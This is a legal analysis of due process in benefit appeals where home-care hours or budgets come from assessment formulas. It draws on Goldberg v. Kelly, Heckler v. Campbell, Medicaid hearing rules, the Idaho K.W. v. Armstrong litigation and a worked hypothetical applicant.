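# Fair hearings where officials cannot question algorithmic assessments

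## What a fair hearing is and how an assessment tool enters it

An assessment tool is a questionnaire with a formula or model that turns the answers about a person into a score, a category, a budget or a number of hours. Governments use these tools to set home-care hours and disability budgets, to sort people by risk, and to rate public employees. An assessor, often a nurse or caseworker, gathers the answers and enters them. Someone who thinks the result is wrong can usually appeal. In the United States the appeal often goes to a hearing officer inside the administration (some are called administrative law judges), and in Australia and Britain it often goes to a tribunal.

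*Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) describes the case of Bradley Ledgerwood, an Arkansas man with cerebral palsy. He received 56 hours of paid care a week based on a nurse's assessment. After the state introduced an allocation formula, his hours fell to 32, though his condition had not changed. A hearing can help someone in that position only if the hearing official can find out what went wrong and has the power to change the result. In some programmes, the official must accept the tool's result, cannot see how the tool reached it, or has nobody to ask about it.

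### What the law asks of a hearing

Much of the American law on benefit hearings goes back to *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a U.S. Supreme Court case about welfare payments in New York City. A caseworker who thought someone no longer qualified took the matter to a unit supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter with reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the papers, and could include a written statement. The recipient could appear in person before an independent state hearing officer only after the payments had stopped. Juan DeJesus, one of the twenty named plaintiffs, lost his payments for refusing counselling and rehabilitation for drug addiction, although he said he did not use drugs.

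The Court held that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, required a hearing before the payments stopped, and it set out what the hearing must include. The recipient must get timely notice with reasons. He must be able to speak to the decision-maker, because most recipients cannot write an effective brief and a written statement cannot respond to doubts as the decision-maker raises them. He may confront and cross-examine the witnesses on whom the department relies. He may bring a lawyer, though the state need not supply one. The decision-maker must be impartial and must have had no part in making the decision under review. The conclusion must rest solely on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing, and the decision-maker should give reasons and point to that evidence. The Court also refused to let the caseworker present the recipient's side for him, because the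 caseworker had usually gathered the facts against him. Much the same objection applies to an assessor who gathers the facts.

Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would now have to keep paying people it owed nothing until a hearing was over. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints, the Court told judges to weigh three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, together with the probable value of further safeguards; and the government's interest, including cost. Applying this test, it held that a worker about to lose disability benefits had no right to an evidentiary hearing beforehand, partly because such decisions depend mostly on routine medical reports and the worker could already see the file and respond in writing.

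Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme for people with low incomes, pays for a great deal of home care and has more specific hearing rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Fair Hearings for Applicants and Beneficiaries* (1979) requires every state to hold hearings that meet the *Goldberg* standard. Under section 431.242, the person may examine the case file and every document the agency will use, before and during the hearing. She may bring witnesses, establish the facts, argue her case, and question or refute any testimony or evidence, including by cross-examining adverse witnesses. The state must ordinarily give at least ten days' notice of a cut, with specific reasons and the regulation that supports them. If she requests a hearing before the cut takes effect, she normally keeps her services until the decision, but may have to repay their cost if she loses. The hearing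 official must be impartial, must have had no direct part in the original decision, and must decide only on evidence from the hearing, ordinarily within 90 days of the request.

None of this text mentions formulas or software, so how it applies to them is open to argument. An agency that brings only Ms Smith's total score to the hearing has arguably shown her every document it means to use, even if nobody there knows how the total was calculated. But the same rules entitle the hearing officer to any agency information needed for a proper decision, and a weight that determines the number of hours looks like information of that kind.

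Formal hearings before federal agencies follow a separate statute, the *Administrative Procedure Act*. Section 556(d), as published by the National Archives, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an order, lets a party offer rebuttal evidence, and gives a right to as much cross-examination as "a full and true disclosure of the facts" requires. In benefit claims, an agency may take some or all of the evidence in writing if that does not harm the party, so the right to question a witness has limits even when no algorithm is involved.

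### How Ms A came to have fourteen hours

Ms A, a hypothetical applicant, asks her state for help at home. A nurse visits her, asks about bathing, mobility and memory, and rates her difficulty with each from 0 (none) to 3 (most).

Much can go wrong at this stage. *Calculated Need*, a 2025 report by Osman, Paul and Weil on home-care formulas in four states and Washington, DC, describes how people forget their last fall, overrate what they can do, or feel too embarrassed to answer honestly, and how assessors miss things. The questionnaire that states most often use for home care looks back only three days for everyday activities. A person whose pain comes and goes can therefore be rated independent after three good days, and a second assessor in the same week would agree with the first. In Idaho, the assessor then had to type the ratings into a separate budget program, and Brown and colleagues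 report that a judge saw this step as a likely source of human error.

Ms A's nurse records 1 for bathing, 1 for mobility and 3 for memory. The formula, which the agency wrote long before she applied (usually a private vendor helps), multiplies bathing by 4, mobility by 3 and memory by 1:

4 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 10

A total from 0 to 10 gives 14 hours a week, 11 to 17 gives 24, and 18 or more gives 36. Ms A's total is 10, so she gets 14 hours, or two a day. One more point on either bathing or mobility would give her another ten hours a week, but she could not learn this from the 14-hour figure.

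The agency sends Ms A a notice with the output and its reasons. If she objects, a supervisor or another reviewer inside the agency may look at the file again. If a private insurer runs her Medicaid plan, the insurer hears the first appeal. She can then go to a hearing officer, who takes evidence and decides, and after that to a judge, who usually works from the hearing record and takes no new evidence. If nobody put the weights into that record, the judge will probably not see them either. The people who chose the weights did so before her case began and have no regular role in the process, so they don't have to explain their choices to her unless someone calls them.

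### Where the weights come from

Ms A's tool is a point scale. Somebody chose the numbers, and anyone who has them can redo the sum on paper. Real scales are longer but work the same way. Missouri's draws on 57 questions and requires 18 of 129 possible points, according to Osman and colleagues. Some tools written by hand admit a person who matches one of several profiles, such as needing help with at least three daily activities, instead of adding up points.

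A regression formula can look much the same:

hours = a + b₁ × bathing + b₂ × mobility + b₃ × memory

A computer calculates the weights instead of a person choosing them. A statistician supplies earlier recipients' answers and the hours (or dollars) they received, and the computer finds the values of a and the b's that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual hours. If earlier awards gave too few hours to people with memory problems, the formula will too. An appellant who has the weights can still check the arithmetic, but to show that a weight is wrong she needs the data behind it, which are sometimes bad. A federal judge found that Idaho had developed its budget tool from a small and unrepresentative data set, as Brown and colleagues recount.

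A machine-learned model may have no such weights. One common design averages the results of several hundred decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no tests that a computer has worked out from past cases. An extra point on bathing might add six hours for someone who cannot walk and nothing for someone who can. A hearing officer working by hand could do little with the code alone, but the officer could have the agency run the model again with one answer changed and see whether the hours change.

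Complexity and secrecy are separate problems. A small decision tree fits on one page even if a machine produced it, but even a simple point scale is opaque if the vendor won't release it. Upturn's 2026 fact sheet *Calculated Need* reports that vendors' proprietary interests keep home-care formulas from scrutiny even when people bring due process claims.

### What can be wrong with the fourteen hours

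An input error is a wrong answer entered into the tool. For example, if the nurse should have rated Ms A's bathing at 2, the correct total is 14 and Ms A should have 24 hours.

A formula error is a mistake in the tool's weights, thresholds or code. Suppose the agency meant to give memory a weight of 3 and a programmer typed 1. The nurse's ratings are all correct, but the total is wrong. It should be 16, which again means 24 hours.

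Poor fit is harder to spot, because the answers are right and the formula does what its makers intended. The formula leaves out a fact that matters for this person. Ms A has seizures at night, but the tool has no question about seizures, so her total is 10 whether or not she has them.

| Ms A's case | Bathing | Mobility | Memory | Total | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the agency decided it | 4 × 1 | 3 × 1 | 1 × 3 | 10 | 14 |
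| With the right bathing rating | 4 × 2 | 3 × 1 | 1 × 3 | 14 | 24 |
| With the right memory weight | 4 × 1 | 3 × 1 | 3 × 3 | 16 | 24 |
| With both of these put right | 4 × 2 | 3 × 1 | 3 × 3 | 20 | 36 |
| With night seizures (no question covers them) | 4 × 1 | 3 × 1 | 1 × 3 | 10 | 14 |

If the bathing rating and the memory weight are both wrong, a hearing that finds only the bathing mistake raises Ms A from 14 hours to 24, so she wins her appeal but is still 12 hours short. The wrong memory weight also lowers the total of every other applicant with a memory problem, while the bathing mistake affects only her.

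To call a weight a formula error, one needs a document or intention that establishes what the weight should have been. If the agency intended memory to have a weight of 1, Ms A may think that harsh, but she is then objecting to the policy. A hearing officer may be unable to help her with that. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a state need not even grant a Medicaid hearing when the sole issue is a federal or state law that requires an automatic change for some or all beneficiaries.

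The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Goldberg* that its hearing rights mattered because recipients were disputing incorrect or misleading facts, or the misapplication of rules to the facts of their cases. A wrong bathing rating is plainly a dispute about facts. The wrong memory weight is close to a misapplied rule, at least if a published rule states the correct weight. The seizures fit neither category, because the facts in the file are true as far as they go and the agency applied its rule as written. A hearing with every *Goldberg* safeguard could therefore establish that Ms A has seizures and still leave her with 14 hours.

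### Why a hearing may leave the error in place

The official may lack the authority to depart from the output. An output is binding when the official must adopt it once the answers are settled. It is presumptive when it stands unless someone makes a specified showing against it; in Idaho, for example, programme managers could raise an assigned budget only on finding that the person's "health and safety" required it. It is advisory when the official weighs it along with the other evidence. A hearing officer with a binding output can still listen to Ms A about bathing, change the 1 to a 2, have the agency run the tool again and award 24 hours. But the officer cannot add hours for the seizures, because that would take an override, which means departing from the output without changing the recorded answers. If a published rule is binding and sets the memory weight at 3, the officer can hold that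 the software does not follow the rule, but if the software's number is itself binding, the officer cannot correct the mistake.

A different officer might have full power to depart from the tool's result but no access to its logic. The memory weight is then the error most likely to go uncorrected, because nobody at the hearing can see that it is 1 or that it should be 3. Ms A can still prove that she needs more help with bathing if she can see the nurse's ratings. Rerunning the tool would show how that correction changes her hours, but without a rerun the officer has to guess. She can also show that the tool leaves out her seizures if the questionnaire is in the file, since anyone can read it and notice that no question covers them. If the agency withholds the questions as well, the officer cannot tell whether the 14 hours already allow for seizures, and may well assume that they do.

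Sometimes a hearing has documents but no witness. Ms A needs two witnesses, the nurse who scored her bathing as 1 and someone who knows how the formula was developed. If the nurse doesn't attend, Ms A can give her own account of bathing, and the officer may believe her, but she can't ask how long the nurse watched or what the nurse took "some help" to mean. So the input error may or may not be corrected. The formula error is harder to prove. A printout can show that memory has a weight of 1, but it takes a person or a design document to establish that the agency meant 3. For the seizures, a doctor's letter may be enough, unless the agency replies that the bands already allow for needs like hers and sends nobody who can explain how.

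Finally, an officer who has the power, the file and the witnesses may still defer to the tool's number. Poor fit will then always go uncorrected, because only an override can fix it. The error in the memory weight will also remain unless the officer is willing to set the output aside or send the formula back for repair. The error in the bathing rating is more likely to be corrected, because changing an answer is not an override and even a deferential officer may be willing to do it. But an officer who trusts the form over Ms A's own account will leave that error uncorrected too.

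Removing one of these obstacles does little about the others. If a state gives its hearing officers full power to depart from the software's output but keeps the weights secret, Ms A may get hours for her seizures but never learn about the memory weight. If the state publishes the weights but makes the output binding, she can prove that the memory weight is wrong and still receive 14 hours.

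## When a formula may stand in for an individual decision

A state that makes its formula's output binding can defend itself with a respectable argument, and most of it comes from decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court. It runs like this:

1. An agency may settle a question that is the same for everyone by making a rule, without hearing each person on it.
2. Once a rule exists, a hearing need cover only the facts that the rule makes relevant.
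3. The formula that turns Ms A's ratings into hours is a rule of this kind.
4. So the state owes Ms A a hearing on whether her bathing rating should be 1 or 2, and no hearing on whether bathing should count four times over.

The law behind the first two steps is old and fairly well settled. Most of the difficulty comes from treating the formula as that kind of rule.

### A paving bill and a forty per cent increase

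Around 1900 Denver paved a street and charged the cost to the owners of the land along it. A city board divided the cost among the lots, and owners could file written complaints for the city council to hear. The owners filed a long complaint, arguing among other things that some lots were charged for more benefit than they received. The council then met in a special session without telling them, resolved that nobody had objected to how the board divided the cost, and confirmed the charges. In *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court held the tax void. Filing papers was not enough, because an owner in that position must be able to support his objections "by argument however brief, and, if need be, by proof, however informal". But the Court saw nothing wrong with the council ordering the paving without a hearing.

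A few years later, the Court decided another Denver case, *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), which Open Casebook's *Introduction to the APA (and Background Constitutional Norms)* reprints. State boards had raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40 per cent, and a company that owned real estate there complained that it had not been given a hearing first. The company lost. Justice Holmes wrote that when a rule covers more than a few people, they cannot all have a direct voice in it. Their protection is "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule". The paving case was different because it concerned a relatively small number of owners, each affected on individual grounds.

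The Denver order was a simple formula: new value = 1.4 × old value. Holmes admitted that it could be unjust. If the assessor had already valued a house at its full worth of $10,000, the order would raise the valuation to $14,000. But he assumed that an owner whose valuation was out of line with the neighbours' had already had a chance to protest it. The company therefore had no right to a hearing on the multiplier, partly because it could have had one on the original valuation. This reasoning helps Ms A's state, which offers her a hearing on her ratings.

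A statute that expressly promises a hearing can still leave room for a fixed rule. The Communications Act required the Federal Communications Commission to hold a "full hearing" before refusing anyone a broadcasting licence. The Commission adopted a rule against licensing a new television station to anyone who already had five. On the same day, it dismissed an application for a Miami station from Storer Broadcasting, which had five. In *United States v. Storer Broadcasting Co.* (1956), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Commission on this point because a duty to hold hearings does not take away the power to make rules. But the Court read the Act and the Commission's regulations as still giving a full hearing to an applicant who set out adequate reasons for waiving or amending the rule. The Commission conceded that it might be wrong to ignore a request that showed, on its face, why the rule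 did not suit the case.

### The disability grid

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) is the closest of these cases to Ms A's. To get Social Security disability benefits, a person must be unable to do her old job or any other kind of substantial work that exists in the national economy. Until 1978, vocational experts usually testified at the hearing about whether suitable jobs existed. Critics complained that the experts treated similar people differently. The Secretary of Health and Human Services replaced much of this testimony with a set of tables, which lawyers call the grid.

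The administrative law judge still finds the facts about the claimant: how much she can lift and carry, her age, her schooling and her past work. The judge sorts each fact into a category (physical capacity runs from sedentary work through light and medium to very heavy) and looks for the rule that matches the combination. The rule determines whether enough jobs exist for such a person, and if they do, the claimant is not disabled.

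Carmen Campbell was a hotel maid with a bad back and high blood pressure. The judge found that she was 52, had a limited education, had done only unskilled jobs and could do light work. Under the grid, jobs exist for someone with that combination, so she lost. She would have counted as disabled under the same grid if the judge had found that she could not do light work, so that one finding decided her case, much as one point on bathing decides Ms A's.

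An appeals court held that the Secretary had to name particular jobs that Campbell could do, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It accepted that the statute called for individual decisions based on evidence, and that the Secretary needed evidence at a hearing to decide what Campbell herself could do. But which jobs existed, and in what numbers, was the same question for every claimant, so the Secretary could settle it once. This avoided a lot of repeated work, because more than a quarter of a million claims a year were reaching a hearing. Ordinarily, when an agency takes notice of a fact instead of requiring evidence for it, the other side must have a chance to respond. The Court thought rulemaking served the same purpose, provided that it had tested the facts fairly.

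The grid also allowed exceptions. The regulations described its rules as covering only "major functional and vocational patterns", and a judge was to apply a rule only if it described the claimant accurately. A claimant just short of an age boundary, or with a limitation that the tables left out, could ask for individual consideration. The Court said this opportunity protected claimants at least as well as the waiver in *Storer*.

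*Heckler* establishes that the Social Security Act allowed the grid, but it does not establish that the Constitution lets an agency replace any individual judgment with a table. Campbell also argued that due process required the Secretary to name jobs, but the Supreme Court declined to consider this because she had not raised it in the court below. She did not challenge the rulemaking either.

Justice Brennan agreed with the result but was unhappy with the hearing. One doctor had written that Campbell could return to "light-duty work", and another that she could lift no more than ten pounds. Under the regulations, light work meant sometimes lifting twenty. Campbell told the judge that her doctor had warned her not to lift weights, and the judge said "Uh-huh" and asked nothing about lifting. Justice Marshall added that she had no lawyer and that nobody had told her the case depended on whether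 she could do light work; he would have sent the case back. Campbell later applied again, and the Secretary found her disabled from January 1981 after considering severe emotional complications that the first judge had not explored. In this report's terms, the first hearing may have left an input error in place and probably also missed a poor fit. The grid allowed for correcting both kinds of problem, but only if the judge asked about them.

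### Is Ms A's formula that kind of rule?

Start with how the state adopted it. The grid is an appendix to published regulations, so anyone can read every row, and the Court excused the Secretary from proving the facts again because rulemaking had been the time to test them. Suppose that Ms A's state has a regulation naming its questionnaire but leaves the weights in a vendor's software. Nobody has had a chance to object to the 4 on bathing, and *Heckler* is then not much use to the state. (Arkansas ran into this kind of trouble in court after it brought in its home-care formula without proper rulemaking.)

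Even proper rulemaking protects some people better than others. Storer, a broadcasting company, filed written objections to the proposed rule and argued them orally. Ms A may have been in good health when her state took comments, and people who need home care have rather little of the political power that Holmes was counting on. But the same is true of almost every benefit rule, and if that were enough to require individual hearings, *Bi-Metallic* would rarely apply.

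Whether a formula may stand in for an individual decision also depends on the statute. If the statute entitles Ms A to a budget computed from a published schedule, and the schedule gives 14 hours, then she is entitled to 14 hours and a hearing could not find a more accurate number. If the statute entitles her to care according to her individual needs, 14 hours is a claim about those needs and may be false. This second kind of statute does not forbid formulas, since the Social Security Act called for individual decisions and the grid was upheld. But the grid settled only the part of the question that was the same for everyone. Ms A's formula turns three ratings into the final number of hours, so it decides how much care she needs, which is the individual question under the statute.

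The state will object, fairly, that the grid did this too, because its answer was "not disabled". The reply depends on how large an inference each tool makes from its inputs to its answer. The regulations credited a person with a wide range of light work only if she could do substantially all of the activities that light work involves. If that finding is right, it follows almost by definition that she can do light jobs, and the grid adds only the number of such jobs, about which Campbell had no special knowledge.

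A bathing rating of 1 does not imply any particular number of hours. Suppose that, of a hundred people with exactly Ms A's ratings, half need 10 hours a week and half need 18. The average is 14. A regression fitted to perfect records of everyone's needs would return 14, and no formula limited to those three questions could do better, yet it would be four hours out for every one of the hundred. A rule could settle the general fact that people with these ratings need 14 hours on average. But applying that figure to Ms A makes it an estimate about one person, and she knows more about her own needs than the agency does.

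Law often works from averages. Drivers don't get individual hearings on whether they can safely exceed the speed limit. A legislature could decide that people with the same ratings should get the same hours of care, even though their needs differ, because equal treatment and a predictable budget have some value. The main question is therefore probably what the statute guarantees. An agency that promises care based on individual need can't treat the group average as that need.

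Whether an applicant can seek an exception matters for a similar reason. In *Heckler*, the Court noted that it had been careful to say in earlier decisions, including *Storer*, that an applicant could show why the rule should not apply to him. If Ms A's state has no exception for her night seizures, it is asking for more than the Court allowed in either case. That alone does not make the formula unconstitutional, since a legislature can pass a very rigid law and the 40 per cent increase in *Bi-Metallic* had no exception either. But the state would be relying on *Bi-Metallic*, where everyone's property value went up by the same percentage, and *Heckler* would be much weaker support.

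### Rule or evidence

This gives Ms A a useful argument that either the weights are a rule or the 14 hours is evidence. If the weights are a rule, the state must have made them as it makes other rules, in public and within the limits of the statute, and a court can check whether it did. If they are not, the 14 hours is evidence about her needs, much like a nurse's opinion that she could manage on that amount, and *Goldberg* and the Medicaid hearing regulations allow her to question it and bring evidence against it. The state should not be able to skip the rulemaking on the ground that the tool merely helps staff estimate need, and then tell the hearing officer that the estimate is binding.

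An agency might call its formula guidance to avoid treating it as either a full rule or evidence about one person. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has both guidance and rules, and treats them differently. A national coverage determination is the Secretary's decision on whether Medicare covers an item or service nationwide. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Applicability of national coverage determinations (NCDs)*, it binds administrative law judges. Under the same section, a judge may not review it or set it aside, but may decide whether it applies to the facts of the claim and whether Medicare applied it correctly.

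The contractors that process Medicare claims issue local coverage determinations. These determinations, like the agency's manuals and other guidance, do not bind a judge, but the judge must give them "substantial deference", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Applicability of local coverage determinations and other policies*. A judge who declines to follow one must explain why, and the departure applies only to that claim. In practice, this is somewhere between a presumptive output and an advisory one. National determinations do bind the judge, but the Secretary must give the public notice and a chance to comment when making them, according to a federal appeals court opinion on FindLaw. On this model, a state that calls its formula guidance would have to let hearing officers depart from it.

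Medicare also separates an appeal over one claim from a challenge to the policy. *Medicare Program Review of National Coverage Determinations and Local Coverage Determinations* (2003), a regulation from CMS, the agency that runs the programme, set up a process for certain beneficiaries to challenge the coverage determination itself. Ms A could use a similar process to challenge the memory weight.

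The veterans' disability rating schedule also binds the officials who use it. It gives each condition a percentage, and Congress told the department to base the percentages, as far as practicable, on the average loss of earning capacity. A veteran therefore cannot object merely that his own loss is above average. But a separate regulation allows a higher rating in exceptional cases, such as when a disability markedly interferes with work or repeatedly puts the veteran in hospital. This is an honest way to use averages, because the schedule is strict in ordinary cases but has a stated exception.

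Medicaid goes furthest, requiring no hearing when the sole issue is an automatic change in the law. Under a related exception in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintaining services*, a state that would normally continue services until the hearing decision may cut them earlier if the hearing shows that only law or policy is in dispute and the state promptly says so in writing. Similarly, according to the Federal Register (1994), the Supreme Court found in *Atkins v. Parker* (1985) that the Food Stamp Act distinguished action on the facts of one household from a mass change affecting much or all of the caseload.

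If the state cuts every home-care award by 10 per cent, Ms A goes from 14 hours to 12.6, and nothing about her is in dispute. Suppose instead that she had 24 hours, the state brings in a new tool, and a nurse uses it to reassess her. She drops to 14 hours while her neighbour gains some. The law has changed, but her cut also depends on the nurse's ratings. If she disputes the bathing rating, the law is not the sole issue and she should get her hearing. If she disputes only the weights, or complains only that the tool ignores seizures, the state has a decent case for refusing one. That case is weaker if the weights are not in any law.

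Here is roughly how Ms A's three complaints would fare if her state gave its formula the status of each of these:

| Status of the formula | Wrong bathing rating | Wrong memory weight | Night seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| National coverage determination | Officer can correct it | Officer can correct it only if the published rule has the right weight | No extra hours if the rule applies to her |
| Local coverage determination | Officer can correct it | Officer may depart from it, with reasons, for her alone | Officer may add hours, with reasons, for her alone |
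| Disability grid | Officer can correct it | Officer can correct it only if the published rule has the right weight | Officer must consider them individually |
| Veterans' schedule | Officer can correct it | Officer can correct it only if the published rule has the right weight | Extra hours only if her case is exceptional |
| Automatic change in law | She gets a hearing | State may refuse a hearing | State may refuse a hearing |

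### Who decides when the output binds?

A hearing officer who must adopt the 14 hours signs a decision that somebody else has largely made. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936) dealt with an earlier version of this problem. The Secretary of Agriculture had issued an order capping the fees that agents could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The statute required a full hearing, but the agents alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and had learned about the case only from talking to his staff without the agents present. The Court held that the order was invalid if an assistant had considered the evidence and arguments and the Secretary had not. Its best-known line is "The one who decides must hear". Staff could take evidence and sift it for the Secretary, but he had to consider it himself. The agents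 got a chance to prove their allegations, and in 1938 the Court held the order void in a second *Morgan v. United States*.

Ms A's hearing officer listens to her evidence about seizures but cannot use it. Whoever left seizures out of the questionnaire decided something about her without hearing from her. On the face of it, the person who decides should be the one who hears her evidence.

The state's best reply is that two people share the decision. The hearing officer decides the ratings after hearing Ms A, and the agency head set their weights when adopting the rule, after hearing from the public. If that happened, the reply seems good enough, and it fits *Heckler*. It is much weaker if a vendor chose the weights and the agency head approved a contract. In *Morgan*, the Court left open whether the Secretary could delegate the whole decision to an assistant, but said the assistant would then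 have to both hold the hearing and make the order; a vendor does neither. *Morgan* interpreted one statute's hearing requirement, though, and concerned people deciding without considering the evidence, so it applies to software only by analogy.

### The same hours from a table and from a secret model

Two hypothetical states award the same hours to everyone. Each uses the same three ratings as in Ms A's case, with four levels per rating, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible combinations. The first state takes public comments and then publishes a table with 64 rows. The second runs a regression on a vendor's computer and releases only each person's result, which always matches the first state's table. Ms A gets 14 hours in both states, and until somebody appeals, both make the same mistakes about the same people.

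At a hearing in the first state, Ms A can see from the table that a score of 2 on bathing would give her 24 hours, so she knows to bring the sister who helps her out of the bath. In the second state, she might spend the whole hearing on her memory, which the nurse has already given the highest possible score. Campbell was in much the same position when nobody told her that her case depended on whether she could do light work.

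Under the table, a person with a 1 on bathing and a 1 on mobility gets no extra hours for a severe memory problem. Raising her memory rating from 0 to 3 only moves her total from 7 to 10, and both totals give 14 hours. If the table is a valid rule, the hearing officer still has to apply it, but Ms A can now take this specific objection to the agency, a legislator or a court. The regression treats memory the same way, but nobody at the second hearing can tell that it does.

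The first officer's work is also easier to check. The officer can cite the row in the table, and a judge can see whether the hours match. The second officer can report only that the software returned 14. If the vendor adjusts the model next month, the hours may change without a new rule, whereas the first state has to amend its table in public.

Publishing the table does not get Ms A any hours for her seizures, because neither state has an exception for them. A complete table is practical only for a very small tool. If each of Missouri's 57 questions had four possible answers, the table would need about 2 × 10³⁴ rows. A state with a tool of that size would have to publish the model's weights instead or, if the model has no usable weights, let Ms A rerun it.

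## Home-care formulas before hearing officers in the United States

Idaho, West Virginia and Arkansas each used a formula to set people's home-care budgets or hours. People in all three programmes could already ask for a hearing, but they also sued over the formulas and mostly won. The judges ruled more often on what the state had told people, or on how it had adopted the formula, than on the hearing itself. Idaho is the most informative case because a federal judge there did rule on the hearing, and because the state is still working on a replacement tool almost fifteen years after the suit began.

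### How Idaho turned answers into dollars

An Idaho Medicaid programme pays for adults with developmental disabilities to get help at home or in the community instead of living in an institution. In July 2013 it had 3,288 participants, each with a yearly budget. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Judges Smith and Clifton (2015) describe the state's budget tool as a statistical model meant to predict a person's needs from their characteristics.

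Judge Lynn Winmill, who has presided over the case for most of its life, traced the steps in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). An assessor working for a contractor visited the person, usually along with a guardian or relative, and ticked boxes on a form of about six pages. For toileting there were four boxes, from "independent" to "total support". The assessor then typed the answers into a computer form, and the software attached a dollar amount to each one. It began with a fixed sum, which statisticians call the constant, and added or subtracted from there. For one plaintiff, K.C., the constant was $24,476.75. The software took off $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation:

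24,476.75 − 3,190.68 + 8,881.87 = 30,167.94

Her other answers moved the total up and down until the software had a final budget, which it exported straight into a letter.

In July 2011 the state reworked the tool to account for where people lived, and the constant dropped from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75. The weights also changed, and needing help with mobility no longer counted. Many budgets fell that autumn. The ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint* (posted 2019) describes A.L., whose budget fell 19 per cent, from $42,491.58 to $34,238.30. Her letter gave no reason for the cut. The standard wording was that the state had used the assessor's inventory and a review of the file, followed by the new figure.

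### What an Idaho hearing officer could change

An appeal went first to one of two programme managers, who could raise a budget only if the person's health and safety required it. Neither the legislature nor the department had defined that phrase. One manager, Jean Christensen, testified that she applied her own judgment and wanted documents such as a physician's report or a psychological evaluation. If she refused an increase, the person learned of the refusal but not the reason for it.

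The case next went to a hearing officer, who could uphold the department's decision or send it back, for instance to have the assessment updated or the budget recalculated. The officer could not change a budget or approve a service that the department had refused. The case could then go to the department's own director, and after that to a court.

In Idaho, Ms A could have her case sent back to correct her bathing rating, but if it were sent back over the weight given to memory, the same software would produce the same number. Whether her seizures counted would depend on the health and safety test, which the manager had already applied using an unwritten standard.

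### The appeals court ruled on the letters

Twelve people sued in January 2012. The state soon agreed to a court order that restored their old budgets until it could send them adequate notice and offer a fair hearing. In 2014 the district court extended the order to everyone in the programme. The state appealed the extension, but in 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, upheld it.

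The state argued that a budget figure takes nothing away from anyone, because people keep their current services until the year ends, then draw up a new plan, and can appeal if the money is too little. Smith and Clifton answered that the figure capped what a plan could cost, so a lower figure was already a loss. They said the chance to appeal did not fix this, because people needed to know the reasons for the reduction to prepare an appeal.

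The state also argued that nobody could expect a budget to last beyond the year, since its regulations required a new calculation each year. The court rejected this too, because the yearly calculation was a procedure for measuring the benefit, and a state that grants a benefit cannot limit it by citing the procedure for taking it away.

All of this concerned notice, under the Constitution and the Medicaid rules. Because the case was at an early stage, the court decided only that the plaintiffs were likely to win on that point. It did not decide whether the tool was accurate or whether a hearing officer needed more power. It also described the benefit as services up to the value of the calculated budget, which could have helped the state argue later that it owed only what the formula calculated. But Idaho's own regulation required a budget based on an individualized measurement of the person's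 abilities, limitations and medical needs.

The state struggled to write a better letter. Its 2012 draft attached the person's whole calculation and the completed inventory, but the district court rejected it because it did not explain why the budget had changed. The objection was reasonable, because the formula and the answers could both have changed in 2011, and A.L. could not have worked out from one year's figures which change had cost her $8,000. A third draft, in 2016, failed for a smaller reason. It let the assessor tick a box saying she had "verified" a change without giving the source. If she had relied on someone else's remark that a man now dressed himself better, he would not have known what to rebut.

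### The 2016 ruling on the tool

In March 2016 the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho went much further and held that the budget tool itself violated due process, because it was so unreliable that it took away people's benefits arbitrarily.

Much of the evidence came from the state's own analyst. He started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the department's systems. Others had missing or absurd entries, including a budget of $24 million. He loaded 998 records into the statistical software, which could use only 733. The judge put the loss at 66 per cent of the original sample, but going from 3,512 records to 733 is a loss of about 79 per cent, so his figure probably leaves out the 1,300 discarded at the start. One region was also substantially underrepresented.

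The state replied that 733 records were enough for statistical significance. That may be true, but the sample would still be unrepresentative if the lost records differed from the ones that survived. The judge answered that so many known errors suggested many unknown ones and poor quality control.

More damaging, I would have thought, to any defence of the tool were the state's own estimates of how often it failed. — 

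One programme manager thought that about 15 per cent of participants might need more than the tool gave them, and the analyst put the share at up to 10 per cent. If these estimates are right, between 360 and 540 of the programme's roughly 3,600 participants might need more each year. The state pointed out that participants spent less than their budgets on average. The judge accepted this but saw no conflict with the estimates, because average spending can be below budget even when hundreds of people need more than they are given.

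The department knew it should recalibrate the tool every year but had not done so, and it had never checked how many people received too little. Christensen explained that lawyers had advised the department to stop testing during the lawsuit. The state had abolished an earlier step in which staff reconsidered the tool's figure by hand and raised 62 per cent of the budgets they looked at.

### The 2016 ruling on the hearing

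The part of the decision most relevant to hearings concerned the booklet, about 20 pages long, for a commercial test called the Scales of Independent Behavior – Revised (SIB-R). Idaho's assessors used the test to score what a person could do and how far his behaviour caused problems, and a few points could change his budget by thousands of dollars. The assessor rated tasks such as asking for food to be passed, added up the points page by page, and copied the totals by hand onto three worksheets.

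The department let people look at the questions and their scores but not copy them, and it refused to let anyone use the booklet at a hearing. Hearing officers declined to overrule it. The publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, said that copying would reduce its sales and that people might learn to tailor their answers to the test. The judge weighed these harms using the three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* and found a due process violation. Someone who thinks the assessor misjudged or miscounted cannot prove it without the page containing the error, and the department did not argue otherwise. A protective order, or release of only the scoring pages and worksheets, could address most of the publisher's concerns.

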